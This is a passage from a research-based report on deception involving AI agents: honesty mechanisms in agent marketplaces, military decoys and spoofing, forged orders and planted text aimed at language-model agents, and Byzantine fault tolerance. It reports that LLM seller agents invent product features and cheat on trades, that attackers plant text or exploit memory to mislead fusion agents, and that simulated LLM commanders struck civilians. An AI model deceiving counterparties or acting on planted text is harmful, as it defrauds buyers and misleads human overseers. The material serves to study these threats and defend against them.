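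Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war squeezes profit margins and so makes honesty less rewarding. But the platform fixed the prices in this market, so the sellers only heard about a price war and their margins never changed. Even if prices had fallen, a seller would still have made $2 more by passing off a bad item as a good one, because a bad item costs $2 less to produce. The result may also be partly due to chance, since there were only five runs and the number of deceptive sales varied between them by almost as much as the average.

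The pressure tests also began with a much more honest market, so the near-zero figures are reductions from fewer than ten deceptive sales. In the main experiment, where nobody mentioned financial trouble, there were 46 deceptive sales with ratings alone. The difference may be because sellers could talk to each other only in the pressure tests.

### How large a stake has to be

The same prices show how to calculate the deposit, or stake, that makes a lie unprofitable. Let d be the chance that a lying seller loses its $8. The lie then earns 6 − 8d on average, while honestly selling a high-quality item earns 4. Lying pays less when:

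6 − 8d < 4, so d > 25%

In general:

stake > extra profit from the lie / chance of losing the stake

| Chance that a liar loses the stake | Stake needed when the lie earns $2 extra |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than $4 |
| 25% | more than $8 |
| 10% | more than $20 |
| 5% | more than $40 |

The extra profit from lying depends on what the seller could do instead. A seller that has only low-quality stock would earn $1 by being honest, so lying would earn it $5 more, and an $8 stake deters it only if d is above 62.5%. The stake also has to be larger if the platform sometimes punishes honest sellers by mistake. When lying earns $2 extra, and the platform catches 25% of liars but wrongly takes the stake from 5% of honest sellers, the stake has to exceed 2 / (0.25 − 0.05) = $10, and each honest seller loses about 50 cents per sale on average.

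Buyers must also have a reason to check claims. In the simulation they learned the real quality for free, but many faults are costly to find. Suppose a buyer must spend $1 on a challenge before knowing whether the claim is false, and wins the seller's $8 stake if it is. Challenging is then worthwhile only if more than one claim in eight is false. If sellers lied less often than that, buyers would stop checking and lying would pay again. The market therefore settles where one claim in eight is false and buyers challenge a quarter of all claims. Doubling the stake to $16 halves both rates.

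A larger stake reduces lying here, unlike a larger penalty for bluffing in the war game described earlier, because a buyer who successfully challenges a claim collects the stake. If the platform kept the stake and paid successful challengers a fixed reward, a larger stake would lead buyers to check less without reducing lying.

A stake also cannot deter a seller who advertises bad goods as good without a warrant, so warrants work only if buyers are less willing to believe unbacked claims. Disclosure theory requires the same inference from a seller's silence.

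### Penalties based on complaints

A platform often cannot find out whether a claim was true, and telling agents to be honest isn't enough. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, told language-model sellers not to make things up. Under competitive pressure, the sellers still invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model.

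Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that uses only the rate of complaints. The platform subtracts it from the seller's reputation, and a seller with a lower reputation sells to fewer buyers:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here r is the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, and D is its complaint rate. The platform forgives complaints up to the threshold τ, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The number c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ makes it heavier for sellers with a good reputation, on the assumption that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints.

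In the simulated market, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. If 17.5% of a seller's buyers complain, the seller is 10 percentage points over the threshold. With c = 0.5, a seller with that complaint rate and a reputation of 1 loses 0.5 × 4.6 × 0.1 = 0.23, or a little over one star on a five-star scale, while one with a reputation of 0.2 loses 0.086, or less than half a star. A seller with a complaint rate of 6% loses nothing.

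The platform can set τ without knowing the truth by taking the complaint rate of the sellers with the fewest complaints and adding a margin. This works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group, since otherwise even the low complaint rates may reflect some lying. The platform can't measure λ this way, because it never learns which buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues assume a value for how much scrutiny declines and leave estimating it from audits to future work. Buyers must also be able to tell that something is wrong. For example, they may complain no more about a false "organic" label than about a true one.

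The threshold lets trusted sellers mislead more buyers without being punished, and λ cannot correct this. Suppose 6% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Suppose also that misled buyers complain 46% of the time about a seller with the lowest reputation but 10% of the time about one with the highest. These rates fit a λ of 3.6. With a threshold of 7.5%, the lowest-rated seller escapes punishment only if it misleads fewer than about 4% of its buyers, while the highest-rated seller can mislead up to 37.5%. Yang and colleagues report that their rule withstood sellers who exploited the threshold, so the gap may matter less in their market than in this example.

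Sellers also have to connect their lost sales with their lies, and language models may not do so. The researchers waited until a seller's rating had fallen, then sent it a short note prompting it to reconsider its behaviour. Sellers that received the note made up far fewer features, while sellers whose ratings could not fall kept inventing them. Neither a placebo note sent at the same moments nor an explanation of the reputation rule in the seller's instructions had the same effect.

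A platform usually cannot make independent sellers install such a note. Without the note, the penalty still protects buyers by steering them away from sellers with many complaints. For all four models they tested, Yang and colleagues' rule balanced protecting buyers and sparing honest sellers better than the other rules they compared.

### Mediation

A buyer can also lose out when the seller describes the goods correctly but never delivers them. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, studied this problem with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. After accepting a trade, it could take the other agent's goods and deliver nothing.

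In the mediated version of the market, the agents voted at the start on rules for a neutral program. Either side could hand any trade to the program for free. If both did, the program carried out the exchange and neither side could cheat. Ng and Shen compared mediation with seven alternatives over 200 rounds. From round 51 they added agents that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 agents.

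| Rule added to free communication | Average honest agent's total gain |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Cutting links with cheats and choosing new partners | 1,352 |
| A regulator that fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 852 |
| Paying to punish cheats | 685 |

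Four of the rules did worse than communication alone. Contracts took several steps to agree, and agents often rejected them or let them expire, so there were only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under free communication. Paying to punish cheats benefits everyone, so self-interested agents left it to others. Under mediation, honest agents lost only the chance to cheat. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the small gap between reputation scores and communication alone may be due to chance.

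They then tried to break the mediated market by replacing the simple cheats with language-model agents, and rewrote the attackers' instructions six times. Honest agents could dismiss most false accusations by checking the public record of trades. The most damaging attackers therefore took a real trade and added a motive that nobody could check, such as a partner saving its best offers for someone else. They also flooded the market with trades they didn't intend to honour. Across 50 of the rounds, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% compared with the market with simple cheats. Their total gain over the whole game fell by 13.3%, to 1,350, but it stayed positive in every round and the market did not collapse.

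The 13.3% is uncertain because the first version of the attack raised honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen think those clumsy attackers gave honest agents more trading partners, but with only one run, the gain could also be luck. Ng and Shen tested the attack only on the mediated market, so the comparison doesn't show how the other rules would have performed against the same attackers.

The mediator in this market guaranteed delivery and did not need to judge quality, because all units of a good were identical. In Lei and colleagues' market, it would have completed the trade even if the seller had misdescribed the item.

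### Checkable and uncheckable claims

Ng and Shen's attackers did the most damage once they moved from stating false facts to making uncheckable claims about motives. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this kind of shift. In its game, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and half of those facts are checkable. The sender decides which facts to mention, and each mention slightly reduces its payoff. The receiver can make a limited number of checks, each of which reduces its own payoff, and then estimates every fact. A sender caught lying about a checkable fact faces a heavy penalty.

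Mahmud and colleagues distinguish fabrication (a false statement about a checkable fact), exaggeration (a false statement about an uncheckable one) and omission (leaving a fact out). They compared three versions of the game with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more than in the standard game. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in this version and least accurate when it could check nothing. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the version without checks also made statements free, so the lack of checking may not account for all the extra lying.

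Omission works best when receivers don't treat silence as bad news. In the smaller, 12-fact version of the main game, receivers assumed that unmentioned facts were only slightly worse than average. This was partly reasonable, because a sender might have left a fact out to save money.

The researchers also ran a tournament in which five models played each other in both roles. The table gives average results for the smaller game.

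| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Receiver's accuracy | Receiver's spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers, and call this a trade-off between offence and defence. Kimi was the best sender but a poor receiver, while Gemini was the reverse. GPT-4.1-mini doesn't fit the pattern, and five models are too few to establish a general rule.

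The last two columns suggest a more specific explanation. All five models were about equally accurate as receivers, so the good senders were not easier to fool. The models differed in how much they spent on checks, and accuracy minus that spending almost exactly equals the receiver's payoff. A model that does a lot in both roles will therefore tend to gain as a sender and lose as a receiver. Kimi stated nearly everything, lied often and checked often, while Gemini left out about half of what it knew and checked less. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits another of their results. When they gave Grok a budget for checks, based on what the most successful receivers had spent, its spending in the larger game fell by 18.7% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

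An owner may therefore want to use one model for selling and another for buying, or at least give different instructions for the two jobs. A seller also has less reason to invent facts when buyers can check them, but buyers still need to ask about what the seller has left out.

### What the simulations leave out

Project Deal involved real goods, but the traders were colleagues who would meet to exchange them. The other markets were simulated. Bansal and colleagues point out that the agents in their market didn't learn from past trades, whereas a real fraudster would keep adjusting its claims until they worked on the most popular shopping agents. Lei and colleagues used one model for every trader, as did Ng and Shen, so their results may partly reflect how that model treats copies of itself. Lei and colleagues do cite some evidence from a mixed market. In an earlier experiment, language models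 sold to human buyers, and warrants reduced cheating there too.

Simulations also make enforcement easier because the program can check claims against the truth. In the warrant market, a challenge succeeded only if the seller had lied. In a real dispute, the platform hears conflicting accounts from the seller and the buyer, and an $8 stake gives the buyer a reason to claim falsely that the goods were bad. The complaint formula assumes that mistaken complaints come from satisfied customers, but a rival could pay for complaints, and a dishonest seller could lower its own complaint rate by buying from itself through accounts it controls.

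Few of these protections were in general use in early 2026. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in trade between agents, found that many of the relevant standards were still drafts or had features that their developers had only announced. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in March 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, would let a client and a provider name an evaluator to judge the work. Its proposers reported more than $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions with no escrow or verification, an unaudited figure. *SoK* warns that evaluators are a new target for attack. A dishonest seller that can no longer profit by deceiving the buyer can try to deceive or corrupt the evaluator instead.

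## False signals, decoys and orders on the battlefield

Armies at war have no platform to hold deposits or settle complaints. Each side has to rely on its own observations, so deceivers try to control what the enemy observes. Their methods mislead different parts of the enemy's force, and some are much better documented than others.

| What the deceiver misleads | How it works in principle | State of the evidence |
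|---|---|---|
| A listener | Fake radio traffic suggests a unit that isn't there | Documented in combat |
| A sensor or image classifier | A decoy imitates the shape, heat, radar echo or radio signals of a real target | Documented for radar and human operators; effects on automated classifiers are not public |
| A navigation receiver | A false satellite signal makes a machine miscalculate its position | Countermeasures are documented; success rates are not |
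| A machine awaiting orders | A forged command starts an action the owner did not want | Feared |
| A language model that merges intelligence reports | Planted text changes the picture that commanders receive | Feared, with some support from experiments outside the military |

### A false call for help

In War on the Rocks in October 2026, Maurin described a fake radio call he made from the Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk on the night of 5 January 2025. His unit was due to occupy a trench the next day but didn't know who held it. The unit knew that Russian forces were listening to its radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone filmed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker there and searching the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had heard the call and told the men holding the position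 to check it.

Cheap talk from a known enemy shouldn't convince anyone, but the Russians thought they were overhearing a message meant for somebody else. Soldiers make calls for help to their own side, so most are honest and a rare fake can succeed, like the rare bluffs in the war game described earlier. Frequent fakes might also have led Ukrainian units to ignore real calls.

The Russians checked the claim before acting on it, and the check gave away their position. An agent that wants to verify a message should therefore consider what an enemy could learn by watching it do so. A hidden camera in the trench would have let the Russians check the claim without revealing who held the trench.

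The story comes from one participant. The soldiers may have come out for another reason, though the short delay makes a coincidence less likely. Maurin also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys.

### Decoy drones and what they cost

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that explode on impact, and sends unarmed decoys along with them. The main decoys are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Maurin reports that both carry a Luneburg lens, a reflector that returns a strong radar echo and makes these light, cheap aircraft look enough like Shaheds for the defence to treat them as threats. According to Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025), some wooden decoys look like large transport planes on radar.

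Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these swarms. Most other estimates are lower. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest, about 40%, were decoys. Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat had given the same split in October, according to Censor.NET's *Enemy uses 60% Shaheds and 40% decoy drones in attacks*. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reported an analyst's estimate of 30–40% for May 2026. The highest figure comes from early 2025, when the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* estimated that only about a third of launches were Shaheds, but called this extremely uncertain. These estimates are probably not fully independent, since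 analysts tend to start from the Ukrainian Air Force's reports.

The mix of real drones and decoys is also changing. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Russia launched more than 1,900 drones in the week of 22–28 November 2026, including 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds. Decoys therefore made up at most about 40%. Jet-powered versions can reach 500 to 600 km/h, according to Sutea in *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine*. A slow foam decoy can't match that speed, so the defence can be fairly sure that a fast drone is real. But fast drones are also harder to hit, and Ukraine stopped 77% of the jets that week compared with 91% of the other drones.

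Sources disagree about what a decoy costs. Maurin puts the price below $10,000, and Sutea puts it at around $10,000. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives $2,000 to $3,000 for a Gerbera decoy and $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. On these figures, Russia could launch between 5 and 35 decoys for the price of one Shahed.

The defender's costs vary much more. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian gunners may fire as many as 30 or 40 programmable shells at a single drone and still miss, and each shell costs about $9,000. Maurin puts the price of a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars, and the price of Ukraine's Sting, a small drone that destroys other drones, at $2,500. The table is based on an assumed missile price of $500,000.

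| Response to one decoy | Cost to the defender | Multiple of a $2,500 decoy | Multiple of a $10,000 decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Sting interceptor | $2,500 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 30 to 40 shells | $270,000–360,000 | 108–144 | 27–36 |
| One missile | $500,000 | 200 | 50 |

### Why a decoy can work even when the defence recognises it

Cheap interceptors remove most of the attacker's financial gain, but they also give the defender a reason to shoot at objects that are almost certainly decoys. Suppose a strike drone would do $1 million of damage on average if nobody stopped it. Let q be the chance that a drone on the radar is a strike drone, and let c be the cost of a shot that always hits. Shooting is worthwhile when:

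q × $1,000,000 > c

A defender with a $2,500 interceptor should fire whenever q, the chance that the target is real, is above 0.25%. If a classifier puts the chance of a decoy at 95%, q is 5%, so the defender should fire. With a $500,000 missile, q would have to be above 50%, so the defender should not fire at the same target.

Even defenders who correctly identify a Gerbera as a decoy may be unable to ignore it, because some decoys are dangerous. Sutea reports that a growing share of them carry small warheads, and Militarnyi reports that some carry reconnaissance equipment.

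Recognising decoys also takes time. Suppose a defence needs 20 seconds to examine each drone and an attack lasts 20 minutes. The defence can examine 60 drones, enough to deal with an attack by 60 strike drones. If the attacker adds 40 decoys and the drones arrive in random order, the defence will examine about 36 strike drones and 24 decoys. Even if it identifies every one correctly, about 24 strike drones will pass unexamined.

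Maurin thinks decoys could overload automated classifiers in a similar way. He presents this as a proposal rather than an observed result, since outsiders can't see what military classifiers decide. He also expects any outright success to be brief, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label known fakes.

On the ground, the costs favour the deceiver less. Maurin prices high-end inflatable copies of armoured vehicles at $10,000 to $100,000. Those prices made sense when the enemy would fire something like a Javelin anti-tank missile, which cost the US Defense Department $216,717 in fiscal year 2021. But according to a Ukrainian commander, a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera, now costs $400 without special sensors or explosives. If one of these destroys a $10,000 decoy, the deceiver loses money on the exchange even though the decoy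 fooled the pilot.

The decoy may still be worthwhile if it protects something valuable. A $10,000 decoy for a $1 million vehicle pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the vehicle by one percentage point. Maurin therefore judges deception by whether it gives a force more freedom to act, as well as by how much it makes the enemy spend.

He argues that a ground decoy meant to use up cheap drones should cost a fraction of $400, and says there is no documented use of disposable emitters at such prices. A US Army battalion may already have something similar. AFCEA's *Army Authorities Expect New Tools To Help Advance TiC 2.0* (2025) reports that one of its officers described decoy emitters that cost about $100 each, but these appear to imitate wireless networks rather than the heat of a vehicle.

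### Decoys that provoke a response

The opposing troops who faced these emitters followed unfamiliar network names, found nobody and wrongly thought their own sensors were faulty. The officer also described an exercise in which deception hid a command post and the opponent fired 40% of its ammunition at a medical site instead. In a real war, that result would be troubling because the law protects medical units.

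A deceiver can prepare for an opponent who uses a second sensor to check for decoys. *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (The War Zone, 2025) describes an exercise in Germany in early 2025 in which a US brigade placed radio emitters beside inflatable artillery guns and hid its real guns elsewhere. The opposing force detected the signals, sent drones or scouts to confirm them, saw what looked like guns and, on three occasions, fired. The brigade's radars tracked the shells back to the opponents' artillery, which the brigade then "destroyed" with simulated fire. The visual check agreed with the radio detection because the brigade had staged both.

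In *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, Trevithick (2026) describes deception as an emerging primary task for the Army's uncrewed vehicles. In October 2026 Colonel Timothy Price, who commands the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany, explained how they could help a unit break through a defended obstacle. Cheap drones would fly into enemy territory to make the enemy switch on radars and jammers, whose signals would show the Americans where to aim. Ground robots carrying decoy emitters would then simulate a breakthrough in one place while the unit prepared the real one elsewhere.

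The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors* describes the decoy plans as concepts, not a new programme. Provoking air defences into revealing themselves is an old tactic, but cheap drones make it affordable to try more often. An automated air-defence system that switches on its radar for every unknown object would be easy to expose. A system that sometimes waited, or used sensors that only receive, would give away less but would detect some real attacks later.

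### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost the signal, but a spoofed one reports a wrong position as if it were right. A spoofed drone can therefore fly off course while its own data show it on course.

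The public evidence from Ukraine is mostly indirect. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Around 50 parts in each Shahed manufactured in China and Taiwan* (2026), Shaheds began carrying four-element navigation antennas in mid-2023, and by June 2026 Ukrainian specialists were finding antennas with 12 and 16 elements. These antennas can weaken signals from the direction of an interfering transmitter. Sutea attributes the drones' better protection to Ukrainian jamming. Russia would have had little reason to keep improving the antennas unless it was losing drones to interference, but we can't tell from the antennas how many it lost or how much of the interference was spoofing.

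Interception figures don't settle the question either. The Ukrainian General Staff put interceptions at 83% of all drones for late November 2026, but that figure combines drones shot down by gunners, missiles and interceptors with drones stopped by electronic warfare.

Interfax-Ukraine reports that some newer Shaheds also carry modems with Ukrainian SIM cards, which let operators adjust the route over the mobile network. An operator with other data showing that a drone is off course could correct a spoofed position. But the drone then depends on a network that its enemy runs. As with the radio emitters and inflatable guns, two sources protect the receiver only if the same opponent can't control both.

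### Forged orders

Unlike a false position, which changes how a machine carries out its task, a forged order could change the task itself. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration in California by the start-up Scout AI. Someone entered a command, and a large AI model planned the mission and passed parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, and one of them blew up an empty truck. Nobody intervened after the command. The company expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready for use.

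The demonstration used a genuine order, so it shows only what a forged one might set off. An enemy could start the whole operation by forging the first command, or might divert a single drone by forging a later instruction. The system therefore needs authentication at every step, though that would not stop false messages from a captured ally, or help if a decoy had led the genuine commander to pick the wrong target.

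There is no well-documented case of an enemy giving a forged order to an armed agent of this kind, but more systems may soon be able to receive one. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) reports that the US Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. If commanders give orders as ordinary sentences, a language-model agent could mistake an intercepted enemy message for an order.

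### Language models that merge intelligence

Modern armies collect more sensor readings, intercepted messages and reports than their analysts can read. Combining these into a single picture is called data fusion, and Davidovic describes how a language-model agent might do it. It could compare a radar reading of 45 mph with a camera estimate of 38 mph and conclude that both came from the same vehicle. It could notice that a drone had filmed four vehicles while an intercepted fuel request was for a different number of trucks, and treat the discrepancy as a clue. It could also describe the situation in ordinary language and pass that description to the programs that handle the next steps.

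An enemy could plant text in such a system without breaking into it. At Pokrovsk the Russians were collecting Ukrainian radio traffic, and if an agent had been reading the transcripts, it would have included the fake call in its account of the battle. Because each step works from the description written by the one before, a single false sentence could change how the agent reads later evidence. Davidovic adds that these agents can remember which sources proved reliable, which an enemy could exploit by building a good record first.

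These attacks are still feared in war, but the closest experimental evidence comes from trading, where fabricated news changed one language-model agent's decisions far more often than planted instructions did. A filter that blocks only instructions would miss most of the danger.

A fusion agent may also receive false reports from its own side. On 1 September 2026, Vladimir Putin claimed that Russian forces had captured the town of Sviatohirsk. Six days later, Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, filmed himself there in the open. London Loves Business' *Ukraine’s Vivaldi offensive punches through Russian lines* (2026) reports a pro-Kremlin blogger's warning that neighbouring units may plan around the front line their headquarters reports when the real one is elsewhere. An agent that gave extra weight to friendly reports would also rely on the wrong front line.

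Public information about how far armies already rely on language models is incomplete. The defence company Anduril sells Lattice, a system that combines data from thousands of sensors, recommends actions and can assign tasks to weapons. Davidovic finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it, but she expects armies to adopt such agents. She cites the US Defense Department's strategy of January 2026, which calls for agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She also cites reports that the US military uses language models widely, including in the 2026 war on Iran.

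*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several earlier US programmes. By November 2024 the military could use Anthropic's Claude on a classified cloud service for tasks such as summarising intelligence. In 2025 a project called Thunderforge began testing human-supervised agents for planning and war games at two US commands. That summer the Defense Department also gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts to develop agents for military work. These programmes show that the military was interested in such systems and was testing them, but not how much any commander relied on the results.

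Drinkall also tested how language models behave when they direct a war. He ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. All three attacked civilian targets, with Llama averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The study did not measure how well the models resisted false intelligence, but it suggests that a commander has reason to check such a model's recommendations even when every report it receives is true.

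Military leaders expect deception of these systems to get worse. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that simple AI tools were already undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that he also said the government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents, which he predicted were "coming".

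Bradley's point about confidence matters because a deceiver can do harm without being believed. He credited close coordination and shared intelligence for the rescue of a downed F-15 pilot in April. Commanders who had stopped trusting their data might not have attempted the rescue.

### Steering an enemy's reasoning

Flooding a defence with decoys uses up its resources but doesn't determine what the defence will do next. Maurin contrasts this with reflexive control, an idea from Soviet and Russian military practice. The deceiver starts with the decision it wants the enemy to make, works out which beliefs would lead to that decision, and supplies information that supports them. The enemy then reaches the decision through its own reasoning and may never suspect that someone else chose it.

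Maurin's main example is Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in northern Donetsk. The Third Army Corps announced it in September 2026, after months of attacks in the area. Ukrainian forces first struck Russian drone crews and electronic-warfare equipment, kept their plans secret and jammed Russian drones, so the Russians had fewer ways to check what they were shown. A special unit then used false signals and stories to mislead them about the battlefield.

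According to Biletskyi, this convinced the Russians that the main attack was coming between the villages of Shandryholove and Zelena Dolyna. They used up their reserves in counterattacks there while Ukrainian forces took Nove, the real target. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi liberates 3 more settlements, inflicts 2,000 Russian losses* (2026) gives the official Ukrainian figure for the total area retaken, 176 square kilometres.

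The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that operations in the area had disrupted a wider Russian encirclement, according to London Loves Business. That supports the claim that the offensive worked, but the evidence that deception caused the success comes from the corps that carried it out. The jamming and strikes on drone crews might have achieved much of the result without the deception.

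The Russians may also have had good reason to expect an attack near Shandryholove, because Ukraine had announced on 20 September that it had recaptured the village. This would fit Magruder's principle that it is easier to strengthen a belief the enemy already has than to create a new one. The principle also suggests why the Allies feinted at Calais in 1944, since German commanders already thought it a likely landing site.

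Magruder's principle doesn't depend on human stubbornness. It also applies to a machine that updates its beliefs correctly. By Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence for a belief is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that an attack will come from the north and a 20% chance that it will come from the south. It will send its reserves to either side once it is 90% sure the attack will come from there. The odds on the north are 4 to 1 and have to reach 9 to 1, so evidence with a strength of 2.25 is enough. The odds on the south are 1 to 4, so reaching 9 to 1 takes evidence with a strength of 36. A deceiver who wants the reserves in the south therefore needs evidence 16 times as strong as a deceiver who wants them in the north.

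An enemy that knew these numbers could calculate the minimum evidence it needed to stage. Human commanders can be predictable too, especially if they follow a published doctrine, but an enemy can't copy a commander and try out hundreds of stories on the copy. It may be able to do that with a captured drone or a commercially available language model, much as Ward and Hexmoor's deceivers simulated their victims' reactions. A story that misleads one unit will probably also mislead every other unit that runs the same program with the same data.

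The agent can partly defend itself by allowing for feints when it judges the strength of evidence. If the enemy would produce the same radio traffic for a feint as for a real attack, the traffic has a strength of 1 and the agent's belief should stay at 80%. The agent's designers can also keep its thresholds secret, change them often or make some of its reactions random. But random reactions are harder for the agent's own commanders to predict, and they need to know what it will do, especially when it controls weapons. Secrecy interferes with command less but may not last, since an enemy can send false signals and watch how the agent responds.

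## Messages from allies when one may be captured

Drones in a team share what they have seen, divide up the search and agree on when to move. They rely on each other's messages to do this, so an enemy that captures one drone or takes over its software can mislead the rest. Engineers have developed several defences. Authentication guards against outsiders who pretend to be members, and the other methods limit what a genuine member can do once the enemy controls it.

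### Proving who sent a message

With digital signatures, each drone holds a private key, which is a secret number, and its teammates hold a matching public key. The drone calculates a signature from the message and its private key, and a teammate uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message. If anyone changes a single character of the message, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

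A simpler method is to give the whole team one key. Drones can still check that a message's sender holds the key, but an enemy that extracts it from one drone can then impersonate all of them. If each drone has its own key, an enemy that captures one can impersonate only that drone, and the others can ignore its messages once they learn of the capture.

A signature alone doesn't stop replay attacks, because a recording of a signed order still has a valid signature. To prevent them, the receiver can send a challenge, a random number it has never used before, which the sender must include in the signed message. The receiver can then reject a recording because it contains an old number. When there is no time for this exchange, the sender can include a serial number or timestamp instead. The receiver then has to remember the last serial number or keep an accurate clock, and spoofed signals can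 mislead a clock set by satellite navigation.

Military systems for identification of friend or foe also use challenge and response. A radar station sends a coded challenge to an unknown aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's transponder uses the right key to reply correctly and automatically. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence is weaker evidence of an enemy because a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong key. Suppose there are 200 friendly and 10 enemy aircraft, and 5% of the friendly transponders fail. Ten friends and ten enemies will then stay silent, so if a crew fired at every silent aircraft, half its targets would be friendly.

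An enemy aircraft without the key can sometimes reply correctly by relaying the challenge to a distant friendly aircraft and sending back the genuine reply. Precise timing can reveal the relay, since radio signals travel about 300 metres per microsecond. A reply from an aircraft 3 km away should take 20 microseconds, plus the transponder's known processing time. A detour to another aircraft 30 km further on would add 200 microseconds.

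A captured drone that still has its key defeats all these measures, because it can answer every challenge and sign its lies.

### Agreeing on an order

A captured drone can split its team by telling different teammates different things. Suppose five drones vote on whether to search north or south, and each sends its vote to the other four. Two of the honest drones vote north and the other two vote south. The captured drone tells the north voters that it votes north and the south voters that it votes south. Each honest drone then counts three votes to two for its own choice, so the team splits up even though every honest drone counted correctly.

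Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, gave this problem its classic form in 1982. They imagined generals camped around an enemy city, some of whom may be traitors. They reduced the problem to a single commander sending an order to the rest, and required two things whatever the traitors do:

1. All loyal followers carry out the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal follower carries out the order the commander gave.

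A team that can do this can also hold a reliable vote, with each member acting as commander once to announce its own vote.

If messages are unsigned, three members cannot tolerate even one traitor. The receiver of an unsigned message knows who sent it but can't prove to anyone else what it said. Suppose a leader commands drones A and B, and consider two situations:

- The leader is honest and orders both drones north. B is captured and tells A that the leader ordered it south.
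- The leader is captured. It orders A north and B south, and B honestly tells A that the leader ordered it south.

A hears the same thing in both situations, so it can't tell them apart. It must go north when the leader is honest, so it must also go north when the leader is captured. By the same reasoning, B must go south whenever the leader orders it south. The captured leader can therefore split them by ordering A north and B south. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such problems are often wrong, and they cite a rigorous proof of this result.

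With a fourth drone, the team can tolerate one traitor:

1. The leader sends an order to A, B and C.
2. Each follower tells the other two what it received.
3. Each follower now has three reports and follows the majority. If there is no majority, it uses a default order, such as returning to base.

The table shows what happens when C is captured and the leader orders everyone north, and when the leader is captured and sends contradictory orders.

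| Captured drone | Follower | Order from the leader | Reports from the other followers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | North | B: north; C: south | North |
| C | B | North | A: north; C: south | North |
| Leader | A | North | B: south; C: north | North |
| Leader | B | South | A: north; C: north | North |
| Leader | C | North | A: north; B: south | North |

When C lies, the two honest reports outnumber its false one. When the leader lies, all the followers are honest, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision. If the leader had told one follower to go north, another south and the third east, all three would have found no majority and returned to base.

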